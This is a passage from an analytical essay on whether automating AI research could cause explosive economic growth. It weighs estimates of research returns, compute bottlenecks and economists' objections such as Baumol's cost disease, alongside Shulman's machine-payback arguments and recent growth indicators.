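|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several | None | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with chips fixed |
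| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also aren't independent, since the same few people made them and several use computer vision. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". Counting one lab's staff misses the ideas it takes from universities and rivals, and counting a field's published papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields.

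The returns determine whether progress accelerates, but how fast it starts depends on the size of the AI workforce. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and will be able to run millions within a few years. They guess that if AI did all the research, software would double every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote. But the first such systems might be far less productive. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

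### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The parameter r treats a large number of poor researchers as equal to a smaller number of good ones. Tadepalli objects that, on this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. As in the model by Aghion and his co-authors, the tasks left to people limit how fast research as a whole can advance.

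If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI cannot do limit research output. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli takes from GATE, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of them about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks. A lab with 1,000 people and enough chips to do the work of 3,000 can never produce more than 4,000 people's worth of research, however many tasks AI learns. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the return to each must exceed 1.

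AI efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, while the number of research staff at the leading labs has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the return of 1.07 for efficiency in the table.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes about 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. The resulting return to capability is 3.45, well above 1.

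If METR's test is unlike real research, as it may well be, I would trust that number less than the efficiency figure. METR chose those 96 tasks for a test, so their lengths reflect how it built the test as well as how researchers spend their time.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. In 49% of them both returns exceeded 1, and in another 37% only the return for capability did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges simply span the published evidence. The more useful finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold, and knowing the exact rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The highest estimate Tadepalli uses implies a return of about 1.4, and the lowest about 0.1.

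### How long does each round take?

In these calculations, every improvement feeds back immediately. But a real lab has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvement.

Suppose software starts at a level of 1 and improves by the square of its current level in each round. If the gains fed back continuously, the level would become infinite by the end of the first round. If they arrive only at the end of each round, the level goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that the level can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time.

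Eth and Davidson had argued that training runs could keep getting shorter. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a lab can use a factor of three to shorten its training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better system. Ord expects this to stop at some point, because each kind of improvement needs some minimum time. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortens each round of improvement, settle at a fast but constant growth rate, and finally level off as software nears its limits.

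A minimum round length would not by itself prevent very rapid progress. If each round took two weeks and doubled the software's performance, the software would improve 67-million-fold in a year, unless it reached its limits first. Ord himself notes that research running steadily at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into each year.

His results also weaken the case for settling the question by measuring r. Whether software progress would explode depends on the returns at every level it has yet to reach, and an r above 1 over the past few years is only limited evidence about those future returns. Ord suggests that governments might require leading labs to report their generation times. He adds that these models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, and that unlimited cheap AI might still do badly at work whose quality is hard to score automatically.

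### Would the AI researchers run out of chips?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, and a lab can run only so many tests at once. If the AI workforce grew a thousandfold and the number of experiments stayed the same, much of that workforce might be left waiting for results.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI blog post arguing that if thinking and experiments complement each other, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. With equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. An elasticity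 of 0.67 lowers the limit to fourfold, and one of 0.91 raises it to about a thousandfold.

A 30-fold limit would still allow a burst of progress. Software that had been doubling every six months would at first double in about six days. But the research effort could not grow further, so each doubling would take longer than the last. With an r of 1.2, software would improve 64-fold in about eight months, and the next doubling would take more than six months.

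One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Eth and Davidson add that small experiments may be enough, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment begins and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

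This view has some historical support. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck, although the simple formula implies that one should have. Davidson found this "pretty compelling" and concluded that the simple formula exaggerates the limit.

He thought the reply was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest models. If a useful test has to occupy 1% of a lab's chips, the lab can run only 100 tests at a time. More efficient algorithms would improve the models in each test but wouldn't raise that limit.

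Tadepalli cites an estimate that suggests scale does matter. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of 2,700 coming from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and only about 2.6 from changes that help at any scale. Eth and Davidson had raised the same possibility, that researchers were making the easy discoveries at each new scale and would run out of them once the supply of chips stopped growing. Gundlach's estimate is the best evidence against a software explosion, though it relies on extrapolating from the retrained models to much larger ones.

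Direct estimates of the elasticity don't settle the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. Chips and research staff have both grown rapidly, so it is hard to tell from past data what either would have achieved alone. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49% applies only if experiments turn out not to be a bottleneck.

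Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments on the research process itself. A direct test would give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. It would show how well extra thinking replaces computing power at today's ratios, but a workforce a thousand times larger could behave differently.

### When other fields join the loop

Labs keep buying chips, and AI can help design better ones. The US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models software as one of several connected research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also funds more research, which restores part of the feedback loop in the 2021 report. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising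 difficulty of finding ideas.

A two-sector example, much simpler than their model, shows why the connections matter. Suppose AI does all the software research, where r is 0.8, and 5% of chip research, where Davidson's 2023 estimate of r was 5.2. Doubling the AI workforce then doubles software research, which yields 0.8 doublings of software. Chip research rises by only 5% of a doubling, but that yields 0.26 doublings of chip performance. Together they add 1.06 doublings to the AI workforce, so growth accelerates, whereas with software alone it would have faded.

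In what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of the other sectors. Bottlenecks between tasks don't change this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research from the start. The main lesson is that output can become infinite even if the returns to software research don't exceed 1, as long as AI also does a little of the work elsewhere.

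Forethought's estimates follow the same pattern. It gives a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but both have to wait for factories.

### A loop that doesn't need GDP to grow

In the software loop, unlike the loop in the 2021 report, better software is itself the extra workforce, so AI researchers could multiply inside a lab while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. AI would have to automate only one occupation, so the loop could start well before machines can do most other jobs. Companies already publish measurements of how much AI helps with their research.

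Different evidence also bears on the two loops. The software loop doesn't depend on whether growth accelerated before 1800 or on how much of national income goes to capital. Steady GDP growth is no evidence against it, and GDP would give little warning of it.

For the same reason, a software explosion would not by itself be explosive growth in Davidson's sense. In their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. However, a software explosion could bring forward the arrival of AI that can do everyone's work. It is therefore much more relevant to Davidson's 45% chance that such AI exists by 2080 than to his 60% chance that growth explodes once it does.

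The 2021 report influenced the software work less than one might infer from the equations they share. Eth and Davidson cite the 2023 takeoff report and Bloom and colleagues' study, but not the 2021 report. The 2021 report took its equation for research from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and the later models use the same equation. The clearest link is again Davidson, who co-wrote both the Forethought paper and the network model.

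## Would bottlenecks stop explosive growth, as many economists argue?

Many economists doubt explosive growth because rapid progress in one industry could leave most of the economy much as it was. Even if an AI company multiplied its researchers a thousandfold, people would still need houses, surgery and transport, and they would spend their money on whichever of these stayed expensive. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who found that industries with fast-rising productivity often lose share of the economy to slower ones.

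In the 2021 report, Davidson called this objection partially convincing, and it's the one his economist reviewers pressed hardest.

### When 90% of tasks become nearly free

Suppose the cost of doing 90% of the economy's tasks halves every year and the other 10% never get cheaper. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that workers stay in their current jobs.

| Year | Cost of the 90% | Total output | Growth that year | Share of spending on the other 10% |
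|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | | 10% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4.7 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 6.4 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7.8 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 8.8 | 12% | 88% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 9.3 | 7% | 93% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 9.9 | 1% | 99% |

Growth stays above 30% for four years and then fades, although the machines keep improving at the same rate. Output can never rise more than tenfold, which takes about nine years at 30% a year. That is slightly less than the "more than ten years" that Davidson required in his forecast.

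The result depends on the assumptions. If workers whose tasks became free all moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise at most a hundredfold, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30%. If they did not move and costs halved every five years instead of every year, growth would start at about 13% and fall from there. So as long as some tasks stay slow, explosive growth can only be temporary, and whether it happens at all depends on what share of tasks they make up and how fast the cost of the others falls.

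### Benjamin Jones and the corn harvest

Benjamin Jones, who built the task model with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed the 2021 report at length. He called it balanced and clear, and particularly liked its account of accumulable inputs. He thought 30% growth by 2100 was very unlikely, but declined to give a probability.

His example was farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But farming's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent, so even a harvest like that adds little to GDP. Computing has followed the same course. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, and almost every industry uses computers, yet economic growth has if anything slowed.

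Jones also argued that bottlenecks can remain even if no task is left to people. If AI drives all the cars, adding more self-driving cars won't get anyone across town sooner, and may make traffic worse. Faster travel requires inventing a new kind of vehicle, and inventions need experiments. An AI physicist that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theory has to wait for one, as a human physicist would. Automating a task is therefore not enough if more machines don't produce more of what people want from it. Davidson's growth models leave this out because, in them, doubling machines and labour always roughly doubles output.

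Jones also doubted that society could absorb the change. He calculated that 25 years of about 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer. Americans today have only about 100 times the income a person needs to survive. People would have to replace airports, supply chains and skills as fast as they built them. Airlines and pilots would lobby against whatever made them obsolete, as threatened groups already do at 2% growth. He added that most people live in countries that haven't managed to use existing technology.

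Davidson responded to the 1,000-fold figure by saying that ten years of 30% growth would bring roughly as much technical progress as the last hundred years did, which is extreme but easier to imagine. The two debated the other points.

Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might do so again. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought we can be sure only that growth once rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but he pointed out that an economist in 1600 who reasoned in percentage points would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth. After this exchange, the precedent is little more than a reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand.

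Davidson suggested that AI could drive explosive growth without exotic new infrastructure by giving everyone what the rich already buy. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people spend more than $1 million, so this would raise output a hundredfold. Doing it in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. Jones replied that this is a different subject. Economists mostly explain poor countries' poverty by corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and nobody had shown how AI would fix those. Davidson thought a shortage of skills also mattered, since skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries there. He may be right, but those salaries partly reflect how scarce skilled people are there, and AI would end that scarcity.

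Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, the one-off gain in income per person would be only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. Davidson's formula gives Jones's answer if the elasticity is about 0.37. Both calculations assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If the displaced workers moved to the other half of tasks, income would reach three times its original level in Jones's case and eight times in Davidson's. The estimates can differ this much because nobody has measured how well an economy could do without its slowest tasks.

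Jones and Davidson ended closer together than they began. Jones said 30% growth seemed more plausible to him if Davidson meant a limited burst, such as a decade. Davidson agreed that such growth is less plausible the longer it is supposed to last.

### Would people want that much?

Dietrich Vollrath, another growth economist, accepted that steady past growth can't rule out an explosion. His doubts were more about demand. When Davidson asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task, he put it at about zero for world output and perhaps 20% for productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital.

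He separated the two because people who get richer tend to work less. Suppose productivity rises 30% a year and a third of that reaches wages. Pay then doubles about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns four times as much by 35 and can retire. If people cut back their work and saving as quickly as productivity rises, output doesn't grow at all.

Davidson replied that once robots do the work, people can stop working without output falling. Vollrath acknowledged the logic but thought people might then choose to own fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

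Vollrath's other argument resembles Jones's but starts from what consumers buy. When refrigerators get cheap, people don't buy a dozen of them. They spend more on things like holidays and surgery, where productivity grows slowly. Growth for the whole economy is an average of each product's growth, weighted by spending, so this shift pulls it towards the slowest rate. Vollrath doubted that AI could do much for a massage or an exercise class, and said he didn't want dinner out with his wife to be faster. He guessed that people would deliberately choose handmade things and pay for their inefficiency.

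Davidson pointed out that some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average. Vollrath answered that Jeff Bezos is about 60,000 times as wealthy as Vollrath himself but does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos invests most of his money, and the luxuries he buys, such as a suit of hand-spun yarn, take a lot of labour by design.

But he agreed that billions of poor people could absorb a lot of growth before demand ran out, and that people might always want better health and so keep building robots to do medical research. He was sure productivity would reach a ceiling, but allowed that it might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level. If output rose that much, explosive growth could last well over a decade. His near-zero estimate for output therefore needs another justification, such as people working and saving less, or productivity approaching the ceiling slowly.

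The reviewers also disagreed about how much to trust the historical curve. Vollrath illustrated the problem with his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. He concluded that a theory of how things grow is a better guide than a curve, and that the report should treat steady growth as the default. Davidson said he had meant to present the two trends side by side, and edited the abstract to make that clearer. Vollrath thought the report's best argument was about research. If the number of AI researchers grew 20% a year, while the number of human researchers can grow only 2%, productivity growth should rise about tenfold, even with ideas getting harder to find.

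### How long it could last, and for whom

Paul Gaggl, the third academic economist to review the finished report, found its assessment reasonable but asked how long the growth could last. He assumed that no one could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly what Bill Gates's fortune gained in a year. Starting from an average of about $23,000, 30% growth would bring everyone on Earth to that level in 46 years, while 2% growth would take more than 600. He couldn't see what purpose further output would serve after that. Davidson suggested that better technology might keep raising living standards without using more resources. The two mostly agree about this century, since 46 years of such growth would easily meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

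In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek points out that GDP counts what people consume and the equipment they invest in. Most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, counts as an intermediate good, so it doesn't appear in the total.

Korinek imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs, whose economy almost doubles every year, and buy marvellous services in return. But those services are a small part of what the humans consume, and their energy costs more every year because the AIs are buying it too. Human GDP rises modestly, or even falls, while the AI economy grows explosively. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios.

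If he is right, an economy could satisfy every condition in Davidson's models without its measured growth ever reaching 30%. Davidson drew on the distinction when he told Jones that 30% growth could plausibly last longer if the consumption of AIs and robots were counted than if only human consumption were.

Two other reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Ege Erdil, found little to dispute. Erdil later wrote the review of the arguments with Besiroglu.

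Karnofsky later wrote that the most important century hypothesis had survived the outside reviews of his colleagues' reports, and that he believed it more strongly than before. A forum commenter objected that two of the three academic economists who read the finished growth report had been strongly negative. Davidson answered that the reviews were more positive than that. He thought they showed that he and his colleagues understood the relevant considerations, even where some experts still disagreed. His answer is a fair defense of the arguments, but it gives little support to his probabilities, because Jones and Vollrath had read all his reasons and still thought an explosion far less likely than he did.

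### Hammond's case for a temporary boost

Samuel Hammond criticised both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects an intelligence explosion and a possibly dramatic acceleration in growth, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

Hammond calls explosive growth a trivial result of models that switch from fading to infinite growth when one exponent passes 1. This is a weak objection to Davidson's version, because only the models that give steady growth need an exact value. Growth accelerates over a wide range of values, and Hammond himself reports that an exponent of 0.68 on capital and AI labour is enough once research adds 0.32.

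Hammond has a stronger argument when he doubts that the return to research would stay at 0.32. In Bloom and colleagues' data, American research productivity halves every 13 years, and Hammond expects the return on adding researchers to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He compares this to Qatar, which can bring in almost as many migrant workers as it likes and pays them very little because one more adds so little. With machines that can do every job, the feedback loop stops if the return to research falls to about 0.1. Hammond doesn't estimate how fast it would fall, and the 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find at the historical rate.

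His most useful example is a pizzeria that spends its profits on making pizza more efficiently. Eventually everyone has enough pizza and wants hamburgers, and much of what the pizzeria has learned does not help with those. Increasing returns within a firm or industry may therefore not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy, which the argument for acceleration requires. An AI workforce would have an advantage because the same systems could learn to make hamburgers, but they would have to improve the new product from the start.

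Hammond also argues that somebody has to buy the output. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse, as with the empty "ghost cities" that Chinese developers have built. But GDP includes new machines, so output could grow as long as owners kept building them. The objection is therefore that owners would lose their reason to build, and some would have strong reasons to continue. Davidson had suggested to Vollrath that countries competing for military power might spend more on weapons as weapons got cheaper.

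Hammond expects something like electrification instead of an explosion. He relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. An economy of 100 units that adds 2 a year grows 2%, but only 1% once it reaches 200. Philippon finds that the yearly gain in American productivity changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. AI would be another such change, with growth speeding up for a while and then tailing off.

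The pattern is a good reason to expect new technologies to boost growth temporarily. But extra output didn't lead to extra workers in any of those 130 years, so Davidson's theory doesn't predict an acceleration in them either.

### Does automating everything change the argument?

Davidson replies to the farming example that past automation always left some tasks for people, and growth depended on those tasks. If AI could do every task, none would be left for people, so the effect would be different in kind from anything in the last two centuries. The steady growth of that period would therefore be a poor guide to it.

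He adds that the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, and no physical limit on any one of them has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. People have improved the task or found a way to do without it. This is decent evidence that bottlenecks eventually give way, but weaker evidence that they would give way quickly, because people had generations to get around the old ones.

Carl Shulman, whose ideas Davidson had drawn on in both his reports, replied forcefully to the economists in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He said that in his experience many economists answer a different question from the one he asks. When told to imagine AI that can do every job, they object that firms would still need managers or marketing, though the AI could do those jobs too. Some revised their views once they considered the scenario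 as stated. He suspects that economists have spent so long correcting the public's fear that machines cause mass unemployment that they now react badly to any talk of full automation.

Part of Jones's review fits this description, since he wrote that he couldn't see machine learning coming close to general human abilities, which was a judgement about the AI of the time. Vollrath's review doesn't, because his near-zero estimate was for AI that could replace people in all tasks.

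Shulman also used the Baumol argument to support the case for large growth. If AI can't improve a sector that makes up 1% of the economy, that sector can grow to 99% of spending only if everything else has become almost free and people are already at least a hundred times richer. He said one can avoid predicting a huge rise in output only by assuming that people want hardly anything AI can make. His extreme case was a society whose people would turn down a private palace the size of a planet to get one more hour with the original Mona Lisa.

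This is the same calculation as in the table above, with a smaller remainder, and it's correct if the sector starts at 1%. The critics would use a higher starting figure. Vollrath's list of things nobody wants to speed up includes restaurants, and Jones's includes transport and health care.

### Would people insist on people?

Some tasks might stay with people because customers prefer to be served by a person. Hammond gives the example of baristas, who earn $17.47 an hour in Washington, DC, even though machines can already pour coffee.

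Davidson noted that, in the task model, a preference for human services could hold back the whole economy only if their share of spending approached 100% and the share spent on everything else, including weapons and control of resources, approached zero. He doubted that every country and company would give up power in that way. If even one group didn't care whether humans did the work, its economy could keep growing.

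Shulman made the case for robot nannies, which some people say no parent would accept. He said a robot could look after a child day and night for almost nothing, with the skill of the best teacher and experience from caring for millions of other children. In a very rich society, a human nanny would cost a great deal, because nannies would have plenty of money and better things to do. If incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to work about an hour for every hour of care they bought, and he doubted that many would look after a stranger's child all day so that a stranger could look after theirs.

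The argument depends on incomes being equal. If a few people owned most of the machines, they could afford any number of human servants, and many people might need the work. But human services would then be a luxury for a rich minority, and so less likely to dominate the economy's spending.

### Rules and slow experiments

Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to block AI that would replace them. Davidson and Shulman answered that a single place willing to allow it would be enough. Shulman's example was the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by offering investors favourable business conditions. He thinks it would allow such AI if doing so could make its people a hundred times richer.

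How long that would take depends on how fast the willing country grew. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output while everyone else grows 3% a year. If its economy doubled every year, world growth would pass 30% in under six years. If its economy grew 50% a year, it would take about thirteen years.

But such a country would need imports. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government already cooperates with American export controls. A few governments acting together could therefore slow everyone for some years, although they would give up the same gains themselves.

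Shulman took more seriously the idea that some steps need time. His example is human reproduction. Populations can grow by at most about 4% a year, which means doubling in about 18 years. That limit didn't matter when technology took a thousand years to double, but it starts to matter when technology doubles every 20 years. If technology doubled every month, the human population couldn't keep up.

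Slow physical processes, such as growing a crystal or running an experiment, could also hold back a machine economy. At 30% annual growth, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, so a slow step would limit growth only if it took longer than 2.6 years per doubling.

Jones's collider would probably qualify. Shulman thinks most chemistry and materials science would not, because laboratories can run thousands of experiments in parallel and replace some with simulations, as happened with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He said he hadn't found a good candidate for a step that would stop fast growth and asked for suggestions. He did name studies of how human brains develop over 80 years, which would slow some medicine but not the building of factories.

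### How quickly machines can pay for themselves

Shulman's main reason for expecting explosive growth is physical. If people no longer limit production, the economy can grow as fast as its machines can make more machines. He estimates that rate from what machines cost and what they could earn.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000, and he estimated that it did roughly as many calculations a second as a human brain. If software let it do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

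Expanding production that fast would cost more. TSMC, which makes the chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of buildings and equipment. To cover that $100 billion from one year's sales, TSMC would have to raise its prices to about 2.4 times their level. A chip whose price rose in proportion would cost about $73,000 and still pay for itself in a month.

Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks that with good enough software one could replace several workers and pay for itself in well under a year. In sunny places, the best solar panels return the energy used to make them in about eight months. That figure leaves out most of the energy needed to build new factories quickly. But the price of solar power has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which would let energy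 supply double about once a month.

The interviewer objected that larger and more complicated creatures reproduce more slowly, so a whole industrial economy might take years to reproduce itself. Shulman agreed that the trend exists but attributed much of it to scarce food. Chickens bred for growth and fed without limit grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks. Large animals also have to learn everything anew in each generation, whereas a trained AI can be copied.

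These estimates are a good answer to the objection that factories can't physically multiply that fast, but they don't fully answer the economists, because the payback times assume that wages stay constant. The first million AI lawyers might each earn $100 an hour, but the hundred-millionth would not, since clients would run out of legal work worth that much. Jones told Davidson that the price of any such service should fall as fast as its quantity rises. Shulman's machines could keep doubling for years while each doubling added less to GDP than the last, unless their owners found new uses for them that people valued.

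### Who expects what

In a survey by Christensen and colleagues, growth experts' central forecast was about 2% a year per person, with a combined 80% range of 0.60% to 3.47%. Over eighty years, 2% growth would make people about five times richer, and 3.47% about fifteen times. Explosive growth of 30% a year would make them almost fourteen times richer in ten years, nearly as much as the top of the experts' range allows for the rest of the century.

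The reviewers, who did consider advanced AI, disagreed with one another almost as much as with Davidson. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that AI researchers are fairly open to explosive growth, while the vast majority of economists think it extremely unlikely.

| Who | What they suppose AI can do | Their view of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Vollrath | Replace people in every task | About 0% for output, about 20% for productivity |
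| Benjamin Jones | A great deal, with bottlenecks remaining | Very unlikely, though a decade is more plausible |
| Hammond | Speed up science and much of the economy | A faster spell, without sustained growth of 30% |
| Korinek | Run an economy of its own | May happen among AIs while human GDP stagnates |
| Gaggl | Replace people in research, and perhaps in everything | Conceivable for a few decades |
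| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all the work in the economy | About as likely as not |
| Davidson | Any job a top worker could do remotely | About 60% |
| Shulman | Match the best people at every job, with robots | More likely than not to begin within 20 years |

Disagreement about whether AI will be able to do every task explains only part of this spread. It matters most for Jones, who wrote that AI might in theory change growth if it could automate everything, but doubted that it would. Economists have no special authority on that technological question, and better AI could settle it.

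Vollrath and Davidson, by contrast, make the same assumption about AI but end up 60 percentage points apart. They disagree about what people would do with a hundred times today's income, and no society has been rich enough to test either view. Korinek questions what GDP counts. If AI systems came to use most of the world's energy and do most of its work while measured output rose 3% a year, Davidson's forecast would be wrong by its own measure, though few people would deny that something had exploded.

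## Have the early signs of faster growth appeared?

If the world economy were about to grow by 30% a year, some part of it should already be growing that fast. Davidson found this objection to his own report partly convincing. During the industrial revolution, manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the effect on total output was noticeable, so an explosion driven by AI should first appear in a sector that could come to make up most of the economy. In 2021 he saw no such growth in the national statistics, which made him doubt an explosion within about twenty years.

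The one candidate he mentioned was machine learning. A market forecast put its growth at 42% a year between 2017 and 2023, but many small industries grow that fast for a time without ever affecting overall growth. By late 2026, machine learning is a much larger industry. Revenue at the leading AI companies and spending on data centres are growing far faster than 30% a year, while the American economy is growing at about its usual rate.

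### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus had looked for early signs more systematically. If information capital, such as computers and software, were replacing labour as in his growth model, the change should show up in national statistics long before growth took off. He ran seven tests on US data up to 2014, covering productivity, real wages, capital's share of national income, and the price and quantity of capital.

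Five of Nordhaus's seven tests came out against an approaching explosion. Productivity growth, for instance, had peaked in the 1950s and been slow since 1970. The two positive results were that capital's share of income was rising and that information capital made up a growing share of all capital. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of national income. Capital received about 40% of income in American business, and that share was rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would take about 80 years to reach 80%.

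Davidson took these results as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040, but they barely changed his odds for the second half of the century. He supposed that such statistics give more warning than GDP and less than figures on machine learning itself, though he didn't know how much warning. That depends on how fast the change happens. In Nordhaus's simulation it takes about seventy years, so we could infer a good deal about 2040 from a lack of signs in 2014. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, growth goes from nearly normal to 30% a year in about eight years, so we could infer almost nothing from 2014 data.

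### The tests run again

A team that includes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell (who reviewed drafts of the 2021 report) now repeats the exercise every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine. The team dropped his measure of how easily capital replaces labour because timely estimates are hard to maintain. They also dropped capital per unit of output because it could move either way. It may rise if firms accumulate machines before the machines add much output, but it would fall in an economy that ran on machines alone, because each machine would produce more and more.

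These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
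| Contradictory | None |

An indicator can count as "strong" evidence just by continuing to drift upwards as it has for decades. For each indicator, the team estimates the trend and the usual fluctuations, typically from 1997 to 2019, and then simulates how the indicator might have moved since 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. The team describes both of the strong indicators as continuing a long drift. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus looked at it. Overall, the lab finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

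The electronics indicator comes closest to measuring the feedback in the 2021 report. Suppose a server sells for $1,000, and the assembler pays $200 in wages, keeps $100 for the owners of its factory, and spends $700 on parts. If the parts makers pay $300 of that to workers and $400 to owners, owners receive $500 in total, so capital's share of the price is 50%. At 100%, machines would make machines without any help from people, and labour in that industry would be fully accumulable. The actual share is flat or falling slightly.

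Only the rating for real interest rates has changed from an earlier version of the tracker, which rated them neutral. Rates should rise before a growth explosion because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Heavy government borrowing also raises rates. In that earlier version, Trammell commented for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that there was still "little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the macroeconomic data.

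### What is already growing faster than 30%

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July.

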